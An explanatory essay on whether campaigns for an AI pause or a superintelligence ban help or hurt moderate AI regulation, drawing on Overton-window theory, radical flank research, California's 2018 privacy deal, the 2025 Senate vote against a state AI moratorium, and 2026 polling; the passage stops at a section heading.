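# Does public advocacy widen the Overton window for AI regulation or make moderate policy look radical?

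## What is the Overton window, and what is the dispute about?

The Overton window is the range of policies that politicians can support at a given time without serious political damage. Politicians who champion a policy outside the window may be voted out of office. Joseph Overton developed the idea in the mid-1990s at the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan. Writers have since stretched the term to cover almost any change in what people find acceptable, such as subscription fees for heated car seats.

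In AI policy, people use the term when they argue about campaign tactics. Since 2023, campaigners have asked governments to pause work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In September 2026, two US legislators unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across almost all tasks. Many other proposed AI laws would require much less, such as safety reports or outside audits. Campaigners say the large demands make it politically easier to pass these smaller measures, while critics say the association discredits them.

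### Overton's original idea

According to the Mackinac Center, Overton developed the idea to answer prospective donors, who asked why they should fund an organisation that could not pass laws rather than candidates who might. He replied that politicians can pass only what is popular, or what they sense to be popular, and he called that narrow range "the window of political possibilities". An organisation that changes what the public accepts therefore changes what politicians can later enact. Overton died in a plane crash in 2003, and his colleagues renamed the window after him. He never wrote the theory down, as The New Republic noted, so most of what people know of it comes from the Center and his colleague Joseph Lehman.

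The model places every option in a single policy area along a spectrum. Overton's spectrum ran from the least government interference to the most, according to the Mackinac Center's (2025) restatement of the idea. For schooling, one end is no government involvement, and the other is a rule that every child must attend a federally controlled school. Almost no politician endorses either end. The window covers a range in between, which in the United States includes district schools, charter schools and regulated private schools. It can move along the spectrum, widen or shrink.

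Politicians seldom move the window. According to the main explanation on the Mackinac Center's website, they are "more followers than they are leaders", while families, churches, the media, social movements and think tanks slowly change norms. Lehman made the same point with a football analogy in On the Media's *How Fringe Ideas Become Policy*, saying that the legislature works only on the last five yards before the goal line and think tanks have most of their influence further up the field.

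The Mackinac Center's 2025 restatement uses drunk driving as its example of a shift in the window. Americans once took a lenient view of it. In 1980 Candace Lightner, whose daughter had died in a drunk-driving crash, founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving and lobbied for what she wanted, a higher drinking age and lower blood-alcohol limits. The campaign took decades, but the public came to agree with her. All 50 states now impose tough penalties, and a politician who proposed to weaken them would be very unpopular.

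An older wording from the Center, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *How Trump and Sanders broke the Overton window*, defines the window by what politicians "believe they can support and still win re-election". Politicians can be wrong about their voters, so a campaign might move the window by changing voters' minds or by showing politicians that voters already agree.

People who write about AI advocacy sometimes use the term "social licence" for public acceptance that makes it politically safe for officials to regulate. This is Overton's idea described from the official's point of view.

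### The popular version and its critics

The idea of the window reached a mass audience in a different form. In 2010 the broadcaster Glenn Beck published a thriller called *The Overton Window*, which sold 329,000 copies in six months. One of its characters describes placing "a false extreme at both ends" so that whatever lies between them seems reasonable. In 2015 the television host Rachel Maddow told viewers that the way to move the window is to "advocate super-extreme positions", after which "slightly less nuts positions" start to seem acceptable. In this version, an extreme idea can make others look moderate by comparison even if it persuades nobody.

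Lehman rejects this reading. "It's not a negotiating technique," he told On the Media. Others have embraced it. The activist Sean McElwee, who popularised the slogan "Abolish ICE" (ICE is the US immigration enforcement agency), imagined left-wing Democrats introducing a bill to abolish the agency and pay reparations to its detainees. Centrists could then propose to rein the agency in, and the press would call theirs the compromise bill. McElwee added that an extreme proposal achieves little unless organised people are in the streets demanding it, a condition that people who cite the theory often leave out.

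The two versions are harder to separate than Lehman suggests. According to The New Republic, Overton thought arguing openly for an "unthinkable" idea was more effective than pushing small changes to an accepted one, because open argument would make radical ideas look normal. The clearest difference is that Overton's reformer wants the unthinkable idea enacted, while a campaigner who follows the popular version may want only the lesser measure.

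The journalist Matthew Yglesias bases his criticism on that difference. In Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window*, written early in the Biden presidency, he accepts the original theory as sensible, if a little banal, and calls the popular one a "mutant". He agrees that comparison can make a policy look more moderate. He writes that Joe Biden's 2020 health plan would have looked aggressively liberal in 2012 but looked fairly moderate after Senator Bernie Sanders had campaigned for single-payer insurance, in which the government insures everyone. But Yglesias thinks that the campaign helped because single-payer is a reasonable policy that Canada and Denmark already have, and that bad ideas do not help more moderate proposals.

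Yglesias mainly argues that extreme positions can provoke a backlash against moderate ones. He asks readers to think of extremists on the other side. In his view, Donald Trump's flirtations with white nationalists made the whole administration look racist rather than making its immigration policy look moderate. Activists hoped the slogan "abolish the police" would make lesser reforms seem mild, but he argues that it led Democratic leaders to treat police reform as a subject to avoid. He also thinks activists confuse framing with bargaining. A legislator who accepts the case for more housing may settle for half of what a bill's sponsor first asked for, but one who finds the whole idea stupid will not negotiate.

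These cases are suggestive, but Yglesias does not separate the effect of the slogan from other obstacles, such as the evenly divided Senate that police reform had to get through. His complaint about insincerity does not apply to much of the AI debate, because people who demand a pause on AI generally want one. The warning about backlash still applies to them, because voters can recoil from a sincere demand as easily as from an insincere one.

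The Center for New Liberalism's *The Myth of the Overton Window* equates the popular version of the Overton window with anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first information one receives. A $1.5 trillion programme seems cheap to someone who has just heard about a $40 trillion one. The essay also blames extreme proposals for paralysis in Congress. Almost its only evidence for this is that Congress was passing fewer laws, which has many possible causes.

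### Contrast, assimilation and radical flanks

Judging a proposal next to a more extreme one can make it seem either milder or more radical. Psychologists call the first a contrast effect, because people compare the two proposals. They call the second an assimilation effect, commonly known as guilt by association, because people group the two together. For example, a senator who has just read a bill to ban superintelligence may find a bill requiring safety audits of AI models mild, or may assume that both come from people who want to shut AI down.

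Sociologists study the same question in social movements. Herbert Haines, in research on the US civil rights movement, coined the term "radical flank effect" for the effect of a movement's more radical groups on support for its moderate ones. The effect is positive if the radicals increase that support and negative if they reduce it. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, link the positive effect to contrast and the negative one to assimilation. They also point out that moderate groups may encourage contrast by publicly distancing themselves from the radicals, while opponents encourage assimilation by trying to tie the two together.

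A group can be radical in what it asks for (its agenda) or in how it campaigns (its tactics). One organisation may only write letters but call for an end to all AI research, while another may block a company's offices to demand a transparency report. Evidence about one kind of radicalism does not necessarily apply to the other.

### What people ask for

AI proposals in the United States run from mild to strong roughly as follows.

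- Transparency reports: developers publish information about their models and risk management, and report serious incidents. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed in July 2026 with Democratic support, would require this of frontier developers, with duties that vary by the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
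- Mandatory testing: outsiders check the models. The FRONTIER Act would also require independent audits, and OpenAI has endorsed compulsory third-party safety reviews, as reported in CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.
- Licensing: a company needs government permission before it releases a model. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, want a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to review companies' plans before development and approve advanced systems before deployment.
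- A pause: development of the most advanced systems stops for a time. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked for six months in a 2023 open letter. The campaign group PauseAI US wants an international treaty, and its founder, Holly Elmore, in *Overton window shift amnesia*, describes a pause that would last until AI is "safe and consensual". Sanders and Casar would halt advanced development until their new department has written safety rules.
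- A ban on superintelligence: Sanders and Casar would make this permanent. Their bill covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, among them a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind.

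The first two proposals are moderate, as this debate usually uses the word, because they let development continue under rules. A pause and a ban are radical demands. "Radical" here means far from current policy, regardless of merit or popularity. Elmore recalls, for example, that a pause polled well after the 2023 letter. Groups that worry about the same dangers can support different policies. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit" for confronting superintelligence but called for "a more measured approach", as quoted in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

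How radical a bill looks also depends on what it is compared with. The FRONTIER Act looks mild beside a ban but demanding beside the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in autumn 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), that draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

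People across the whole range also disagree about preemption, in which a federal rule overrides or blocks state laws. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want uniform national standards in place of a patchwork of state ones, so someone may like the bill's audits and still oppose it because it would override state laws.

### Three outcomes that people confuse

Arguments about whether advocacy "works" often confuse three results: what the public accepts, how moderate a proposal looks, and what becomes law. Polls can measure acceptance, but acceptance differs from salience, the weight people give an issue when they vote or act. A large majority may favour a pause without considering it when they vote. How moderate a proposal looks is also separate from whether people support it, since they may oppose a measure they find mild or want one they find drastic.

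That last result depends on much besides opinion, including committee chairs, floor time, lobbying and the president. By mid-September 2026, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none of those had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

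The same campaign can make the public more willing to accept AI regulation and make a moderate bill look radical to legislators. Suppose a group spends a year advertising and marching for a ban on superintelligence. More voters conclude that AI is dangerous, and support for compulsory audits rises from 60 to 70 per cent. Meanwhile, opponents describe the audit bill as a first step towards the ban. Two senators whose votes the bill needs start to see it as anti-technology and withdraw their support, so it fails. Whether the campaign looks successful depends on whether we measure public opinion or legislation.

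### The two claims about AI advocacy

Campaigners for a pause claim that public advocacy widens the window. They argue that protests, letters and plain talk about danger persuade voters, whose support gives officials social licence to act. Proposing a pause also makes audits or licensing look moderate, and it shifts the burden of proof to companies, which must show that their models are safe. Elmore offers the three years to June 2026 as evidence. When she began organising, AI safety experts in Berkeley told her that a pause was almost impossible, that talk of human extinction was too "weird" for a mass movement, and that the issue had no salience. By June 2026 the former presidential candidate Mitt Romney was calling extinction risk from AI an urgent national priority, and the White House had used export controls to cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable model, which Elmore counts as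 a partial pause.

Critics claim that the same advocacy makes moderate policy look radical. Most voters and legislators don't read bills closely, so they judge a proposal by the people and demands they associate with it, and the AI industry's allies have an incentive to present an audit requirement as a step towards a shutdown. If one party takes up the call for a pause, the other may turn against all AI safety measures. People who work quietly on safety, inside government or alongside the companies, also fear that protesters' conduct will damage the trust and access their work depends on. These critics expect the outcome Yglesias describes in his account of police reform, where the radical demand fails and politicians who might have backed something smaller decide to avoid the subject.

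## How can public pressure make it politically safe to regulate AI?

A legislator who privately thinks an AI safety law is sensible may still have good reasons to avoid supporting it. Most voters will never hear about the vote, but companies that dislike the law will, and they can pay for advertisements against its supporters. Advocates who speak of social licence believe that public pressure makes it politically safer to support such a law.

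Public pressure can make it politically safe to regulate AI by raising the issue's salience. Protests, news coverage and phone calls to congressional offices can make more people remember AI regulation when they vote, even if nobody's opinion changes.

Officials can also learn that their colleagues agree with them. Suppose thirty senators privately favour a testing rule, but each assumes that the others would find it alarmist. All thirty stay quiet, and their silence seems to confirm the assumption. If a few speak up, or if constituents ring every office in the same week, the rest discover that others share their view, and each new supporter makes it safer for the next to speak. Political scientists call this sudden growth in open support a preference cascade.

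In August 2025 a group of technology companies and investors, including Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, pledged $200 million to two new super PACs, committees that can spend without limit on elections. Woolf reports in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that they planned to target politicians sceptical of AI in the 2026 midterm elections. A legislator who expects such spending needs some reason to think that support from voters will offset it.

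Public pressure may also change which choice looks politically safe. Doing nothing is normally safe, because few voters blame a politician for a law that never reached a vote. Once people are worried about AI, a politician who blocked a modest law may have to explain that decision after an accident, so supporting the law starts to look safer.

### How much is salience worth?

Researchers have tested some of these steps on legislators and their staff, but a hypothetical example also shows why broad support may not be enough. Suppose 78 per cent of voters favour an AI rule and 8 per cent oppose it, a split as lopsided as in some real polls on AI. If 1 per cent of each side votes on this issue alone, a legislator who backs the rule gains 0.78 points of the vote and loses 0.08, a net gain of 0.7 points. If 4 per cent do, the net gain is 2.8 points.

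If an industry lobby can take 1.5 points from the same legislator through advertising, backing the rule hurts the legislator at the lower level of salience but helps at the higher level. The break-even point is a little over 2 per cent.

| Supporters who vote on the issue | Opponents who vote on the issue | Net change in vote share | After the lobby's campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | +0.7 points | −0.8 points |
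| 4% | 4% | +2.8 points | +1.3 points |
| 1% | 10% | about 0 | −1.5 points |
| 4% | 10% | +2.3 points | +0.8 points |

The third row shows how a small minority can cancel out a large majority. If opponents are about ten times as likely as supporters to vote on the issue, the legislator gains nothing from a 70-point lead in the polls. A campaign can therefore backfire by making existing opponents angrier, even if it converts nobody to the other side.

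### Elmore's case for outside pressure

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US distinguishes between an inside game and an outside game. Inside players work within the system they want to change, for example by taking jobs at AI companies or advising governments. Outside players put pressure on it through protests, open letters and the press. When Elmore drew this distinction in 2023, she thought people worried about AI were neglecting the outside game. They had formed their habits when most of the public would have dismissed the danger as science fiction.

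Her model came from animal advocacy, where she had worked. The Humane League, an animal welfare group, asks food companies for voluntary commitments, but it also holds protests. Companies know that a more radical group, such as Direct Action Everywhere, might otherwise break into a farm at night, take some of the animals and film the conditions, so a negotiated commitment looks better to them.

Elmore expected something similar in AI. Outside organisations that test models depend on the developers for access and have to worry about losing it. If the public distrusted the developers enough, she argued, the companies might beg for testing to ease the pressure. Politicians who wanted licensing could point to their voters when industry lobbyists objected. Protesters would only need to show what the public wanted the law to achieve, and specialists could draft it. She also feared that insiders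 who rely on AI companies for access or a salary become too sympathetic to them.

The record of advocates who work directly with policymakers gives some support to the case for public pressure. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists their achievements, including the transparency rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act. Trump rescinded the order, and the EU has since postponed some of the Act's duties. Officials find it easier to undo rules that no organised group of voters will defend. Still, a president can quickly revoke a predecessor's order, and it is hard to say whether a larger movement would have stopped Trump from doing so.

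Like her critics, Elmore feared that the issue would become partisan, which she considered the biggest risk of her own strategy. She recommended a coalition so broad that nobody could identify it with one party, but conceded that campaigners could do little else about it. She worried less that protesters would embarrass the insiders, arguing that as more people form their own views about AI, any one group's conduct should matter less to the rest.

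### Bargaining with a stricter law

The farm example also contains a mechanism that does not depend on changing anyone's opinion. Consider an opponent of regulation who can either accept a moderate law, M, or keep fighting. If the opponent fights, a stricter law, X, passes with probability p, and otherwise the status quo survives. Write U for the value the opponent places on each outcome. Accepting M is then the better choice if

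U(M) ≥ p·U(X) + (1 − p)·U(status quo).

Suppose the opponent values the status quo at 0, the moderate law M at −2 and the stricter law X at −10. If X has probability p of passing when the opponent fights M, fighting has an expected value of −10p, so the opponent accepts M once p reaches 0.2. If X has only a 10 per cent chance, the opponent loses 1 on average by fighting and 2 by accepting M, so the threat of X is too weak to make it accept M.

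A harsher demand can lower the threshold. If a total ban is worth −40 to the same opponent, a 5 per cent chance of it is enough. But if the ban has only a 1 per cent chance of passing, the expected loss is 0.4, which the opponent can ignore. A harsher demand therefore helps only if its chance of success falls more slowly than its harshness rises. The effort of fighting also lowers the threshold. If the campaign against X is itself worth −1 to the opponent, the original threshold drops from 0.2 to 0.1.

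This is different from a contrast effect, because the opponent may dislike M as much as ever and accept it anyway.

California's 2018 privacy law followed this pattern closely. In 2017 the state's legislators gave in to technology companies and let a privacy bill stall, according to CalMatters' *How did California's new law come about?*. Californians can bypass the legislature by collecting enough signatures to put a proposed law to a statewide vote. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer who began to worry about privacy after talking to a Google engineer, spent nearly $3.5 million on an initiative to give consumers more control over their data, according to CapRadio's *How one California voter conquered the trillion dollar tech industry* (2018).

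While Mactaggart's campaign was collecting signatures, news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. One of Mactaggart's allies told Nicholas Confessore of The New York Times Magazine that it suddenly became easy to get people to sign. Facebook had been a top donor to the campaign against the initiative, but it stopped contributing. Mactaggart told The Verge that the measure was polling well.

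The California privacy initiative became eligible for the November ballot on June 25, and its sponsors could withdraw it only until June 28, according to the California Secretary of State (2018). Mactaggart promised to withdraw it if the legislature passed an acceptable bill and the governor signed it in time. Companies had a strong reason to take the offer, because legislators could revise an ordinary statute later, while changing the voters' version would have required two-thirds of both chambers. The Internet Association, whose members included Google, Amazon and Facebook, objected to much of the bill but said that it would not block it "because it prevents the even worse ballot initiative from becoming law", as quoted in MediaPost's *Tech Companies Won't Fight California Privacy Proposal*.

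The bill passed on June 28 with no votes against it, and the governor signed it the same day. Jay Obernolte, now a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act in Congress, was then a Republican in the state Assembly. He argued during the debate that legislators could balance privacy and commerce better than an initiative could.

The companies also won limits on people's right to sue, and after a coalition funded by technology giants objected, legislators dropped amendments that Mactaggart had suggested (Bollag, 2018, *California lawmakers advance last-minute data privacy bill*). Media Alliance, an advocacy group that preferred the initiative, called the result a "sellout deal".

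This is better evidence of bargaining than most political anecdotes because the industry explained its own reasons. The Cambridge Analytica scandal might have pushed legislators to act anyway, but it does not easily explain why they finished in a week. The case is less encouraging for people who make very radical demands. Mactaggart asked for a stricter version of the same kind of law, his measure had a real chance, and he could formally withdraw it. Nobody can withdraw the demand for a ban on superintelligence on behalf of everyone who makes it. A company that accepts compulsory audits may still have to fight the ban the following year, perhaps against a stronger movement, so it has a reason to resist the audits as well.

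Campaigners have since used the same tactic on AI. After California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill written by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, the group proposed a ballot initiative with similar provisions. OpenAI responded in December 2025 with a competing measure modelled on a bill that Newsom had signed. The two sides merged their proposals the next month. According to CalMatters (2026), the joint version dropped a ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk. It required independent audits but removed individuals' right to sue, leaving enforcement to the state attorney general (Axios, *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure*, 2026). A company facing a credible threat can respond by proposing a moderate law of its own and negotiating from there.

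### The 99–1 vote against a moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to Trump's main tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, had proposed the idea the year before, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas championed it in the Senate. Supporters argued that differing state rules would slow American companies in their race with China. The measure was the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

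Few people noticed the clause until the House had passed the bill. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a prominent Trump supporter, then admitted that she had voted for the bill without knowing the clause was there. She threatened to vote against the bill if the Senate left the clause in.

Cruz accidentally gave opponents a better argument by turning an abstract dispute about federal power into a threat to rural internet connections. Under Senate rules, a budget bill can pass with a simple majority but must stick to budgetary matters, so he tied the moratorium to federal grants for AI and broadband. According to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), advocacy groups warned that states with AI laws could lose their share of a $42 billion broadband programme, not just of the $500 million set aside for AI.

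The opposition eventually included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and once Trump's press secretary, led the governors. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that her legislature had just passed AI-related protections for children and would not meet again for two years. The advocacy arm of the conservative Heritage Foundation and more than 140 civil society groups also opposed the clause, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Bereaved parents wrote to Congress, including Megan Garcia, who was suing a chatbot company that she said had pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself.

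Even so, the moratorium nearly survived. On Sunday, June 29, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, its loudest Republican critic, reached a compromise with Cruz under which the ban would last five years and exempt laws protecting children and musicians. According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, the legal research group LawAI produced an analysis that night suggesting that the exemptions might not work. States could still lose the power to enforce rules that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders the next day.

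On Monday morning the conservative lawyer Mike Davis asked Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, for the first hour of his show, *War Room*. They and their guests spent the day urging viewers to call their senators and stop what they called "AI amnesty". *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* reports Davis's claim that 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts. In private, Bannon promised Blackburn his audience's support if she abandoned the deal, and Davis urged Trump's staff to keep the president out of it.

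By 8pm Blackburn had rejected the compromise. An hour later she filed an amendment with the Democrat Maria Cantwell to delete the entire clause. Her office disputes that Bannon persuaded her. Two other Republicans, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, were also expected to join the Democrats, which made the expected vote 50–50 until Susan Collins of Maine signed on too. Lobbyists hoped Trump would speak up for the moratorium overnight, but he did not. Shortly after 4am on Tuesday, July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, with Cruz in the majority.

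Opinion changed less than the final vote count suggests. Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst, says that the real margin was very close, and that Republican leaders knew they had lost and arranged a show of unity before the vote on the full bill. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Chilson in *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, accepts this but thinks that a smaller preference cascade had already persuaded the leaders to give up. That reading fits the order of events, since Collins signed on only after Blackburn had changed sides. It also fits the reluctance of most senators to be on record defending a lost cause.

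### Why senators believed the callers

Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that public pressure worked in this case because policymakers believed the opposition was genuine. They had good reason to, since Republican governors were risking a quarrel with a Republican president and many objectors had something specific to lose, such as a state law they had just passed. It would also have been hard to portray a dockworkers' union and the Heritage Foundation as fronts for the same interest.

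Cruz tried to discredit the opposition by association. He blamed China, Governor Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups", but Brown and O'Brien (2025) point out in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that he left out the many Republican officials who had opposed him. Republican senators could see that his description did not fit their own governors.

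Opposition can be genuine even when it is organised, as it was when Bannon and Davis told people to call. Transformer also credits AI safety groups, including Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, with campaigning and coalition-building that may have been necessary to change Blackburn's mind. But Leicht says the calls did not appear to come from an AI safety movement. PauseAI played a very small part compared with Bannon. He argues that supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed the calls as manufactured if safety organisations had previously tried to build a movement on the populist right. This is speculation, but he adds that senior administration officials already watch where AI safety money goes and discount advice linked to its main funders.

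The vote is good evidence that public pressure can beat a well-funded industry, but it shows little about the effect of radical demands, because hardly anyone in the fight was calling for a pause. Mowshowitz noticed that the moratorium's opponents scarcely mentioned catastrophic risk and talked instead about child safety, copyright and the power of Big Tech. Blackburn had accepted a moratorium when she thought it would spare the laws she cared about, and Transformer guesses that a moratorium blocking only laws on extreme risks would have passed. Opponents also just had to stop a proposal, which is easier than passing one. To pass an audit law, campaigners would need to hold a coalition together through committees, both chambers and a possible veto.

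### Do ordinary citizens have any influence?

The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 national policy issues from 1981 to 2002, comparing what average citizens, affluent citizens and organised interest groups wanted with what the US government did. The average citizen's opinion appeared to matter when considered alone, but its effect was "near-zero" once Gilens and Page accounted for the other two groups, as quoted in the USC Bedrosian Center's *Effect of Average American on U.S. Government's Policies*. If the same holds for AI, a rule with 78 per cent support could fail simply because wealthy people and companies dislike it.

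Average and affluent Americans agreed on most of the issues Gilens and Page studied, so average citizens often got the policies they wanted, though not necessarily because they wanted them. This agreement also makes it hard to separate the two groups' influence. More importantly for campaigners, the study measured what people told pollsters, whether or not they cared enough to act. Gilens and Page also found that membership organisations had some influence of their own, although business groups had more. This is consistent with Elmore's view that people need to organise before their opinions count.

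Political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that business has less influence on issues that voters follow closely. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he studied the rules on corporate takeovers in several European countries and Japan. Managers generally got the rules they wanted when voters paid little attention, because politicians relied on business expertise and had no votes to gain by challenging it. Lobbying skill counted for less on more visible issues, such as executive pay, because politicians could win votes by opposing business. Most of the policies that Gilens and Page examined never became major public controversies, so an average across all of them could hide the effect of public pressure on the few that did.

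The moratorium fits Culpepper's argument well. It advanced as an obscure clause in a 940-page bill and failed within weeks of becoming a public fight. But attention does not guarantee that the majority wins. In April 2013, four months after the massacre at Sandy Hook Elementary School, the Senate blocked wider background checks for gun buyers, even though about nine in ten Americans supported them. Gun owners who opposed new controls had long been more likely to base their vote on the issue than people who favoured them, much like the opponents in the third row of the table.

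Opponents of regulation also keep working after the public has moved on. Technology companies spent 2019 trying to weaken California's privacy law before it took effect, according to CalMatters. The same week the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws, Representative Brett Guthrie, whose committee had put it in the House bill, said he would look for another way to override those laws.

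## What does the public want from AI regulation, and what moves people to act?

American voters strongly favour compulsory safety rules for advanced AI. In polls, most choose such rules over a ban, but most also choose a ban over no regulation. Far fewer people take action, and many of those who do are trying to stop data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models.

### Safeguards, a ban or no regulation

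For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely US voters in June to choose between two policies at a time. "No regulation" meant no new duties for developers, with users responsible for anything illegal. A safeguards option would require developers to protect their most advanced models against extreme risks, such as helping someone make a bioweapon or escaping human control. A ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until research showed they would be safe. This ban is closer to a pause than to the permanent ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Casar want.

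The institute also asked voters about data centres in their own community. Each pair of percentages in the table gives the share for the option named first, then for the other. The remaining voters were unsure.

| Choice | All voters | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards, or no regulation | 78–8 | 82–7 | 77–9 |
| Safeguards, or a temporary ban | 66–21 | 64–26 | 69–18 |
| A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63–17 | 73–11 | 56–24 |
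| No local data centres, or data centres without AI rules | 57–21 | 63–19 | 49–30 |
| Local data centres with AI safeguards, or none | 47–38 | 44–44 | 54–29 |

The AI Policy Institute writes that its central questions gave voters the counterargument to regulation, but the wording in *AI Toplines* (2026) shows that these questions did not. The safeguards option mentioned bioweapons, but nothing in the choice mentioned slower innovation or competition with China. Support was usually lower elsewhere in the survey, where the institute did include opponents' arguments. Voters backed a bill requiring safety tests before release by 71 to 13, a formal review process by 65 to 19, and government testing for national security risks by 59 to 23. These are still large majorities, but 78 per cent is the top of the range.

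The sample is another reason for caution, because the institute recruited people through online panels that anyone can volunteer to join. Its stated margin of error, 4.2 points, does not account for differences between volunteers and other voters. In 2023 the institute paid the pollster YouGov to repeat some of the questions and got similar answers, but YouGov also relies on a panel of volunteers.

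### Whose position is radical?

A temporary ban on AI development is radical compared with current federal policy, which is close to "no regulation" because Congress has not passed a general safety law for frontier AI. But voters rank safeguards first, a temporary ban second and no regulation last, and the order is the same for Republicans and Democrats. A legislator who opposes every rule is therefore further from the typical voter than one who supports a temporary ban.

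The institute interprets the 63 per cent as a rejection of unregulated AI more than a call for prohibition, and its own figures support that. At least 42 per cent of respondents chose the ban over no regulation but not over safeguards, so the result does not mean that most voters want a ban.

In one survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, but only 21 per cent chose a ban when safeguards were also an option. Campaigners for a pause can cite the first figure, and their opponents can cite the second. The two answers are compatible, because people readily agree with a cautious statement that mentions no drawbacks, and some may think that safeguards would provide the control they want.

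The ranking suggests a risk for companies that try to block every moderate bill. If they succeed, voters must choose between a ban and nothing, and more voters prefer the ban. But the survey cannot show whether hearing about a ban makes safeguards look milder. Testing that would take an experiment in which only some people hear about the ban.

The results on preemption are also less clear than they look. The institute calls preemption the weakest proposal in the survey because only 16 per cent of voters said that states should not be allowed to regulate AI. While 20 per cent would let states set their own rules, half of voters would let them do so only until Congress passes a law. Some of that half might accept the FRONTIER Act, which would replace state rules with national ones.

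### Did safeguards reduce opposition to data centres?

*Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports a fall from 57 to 38 per cent. The full breakdown of answers from the AI Policy Institute (2026) lists all 1,007 respondents under both questions, so the same people were asked about an unregulated data centre and a regulated one, although the announcement sounds like it describes an experiment with a separate group for each.

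The 19-point drop in support for a ban could have happened without anyone changing their mind. A voter who most prefers a data centre with safeguards, then no data centre, then an unregulated one would choose "no data centres" when safeguards aren't offered and "safeguards" when they are. At least 19 per cent of respondents stopped choosing the ban when safeguards became available, though some of them may have become unsure instead of choosing the data centre.

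The safeguards option was also generous, perhaps much more so than what a real company would offer. It could include worker retraining as well as safety and transparency rules, and respondents did not have to weigh any cost.

Still, 38 per cent would keep data centres out even if offered all of this, while 21 per cent preferred a ban on more powerful AI to safeguards. By that measure, more people are committed to a local ban on data centres than to a ban on more powerful AI.

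### What other pollsters found

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania is a useful check because it has no AI bill to promote and uses a probability-based panel, which is made up of people recruited at random, not volunteers. It surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July 2026, and *opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reported that 68 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. This agrees with the general direction of the AI Policy Institute's survey, but it does not show which rules people want.

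Voters also seem willing to make some sacrifice for stricter AI rules. In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to weigh such rules against America's lead over China, and a majority chose the rules (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. Most voters in an earlier Change Research survey also wanted to keep the American lead, so a politician would take less political risk by promising both than by asking voters to give up the lead.

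Opinion on data centres is less settled and depends heavily on how the question is worded. Annenberg found that 61 per cent opposed a local data centre, 12 points more than four months earlier. The *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), from the National Security Institute at the University of Virginia, reported that willingness to support one had fallen from just under half to about 20 per cent in six months. Yet in May, Napolitan News Service (2026) described data centres as the facilities behind remote work, telehealth and streaming, without mentioning AI, electricity or water, and found that 49 per cent favoured one in their community and 40 per cent were opposed.

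Some of the anger at data centres may reflect wider resentment of AI, which is how Morrone (2026) treats it in *Data centers become the face of AI backlash*. The article describes polling by Milltown Partners, a consultancy that advises leading AI companies, which found that only a small fraction of opponents live near a data centre. In the Annenberg results, however, opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points while the share who expected AI to affect the country badly stayed at about 39 per cent and the share who wanted more regulation did not change. If people were turning against AI in general, both shares should probably have risen too.

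### Agreement is not salience

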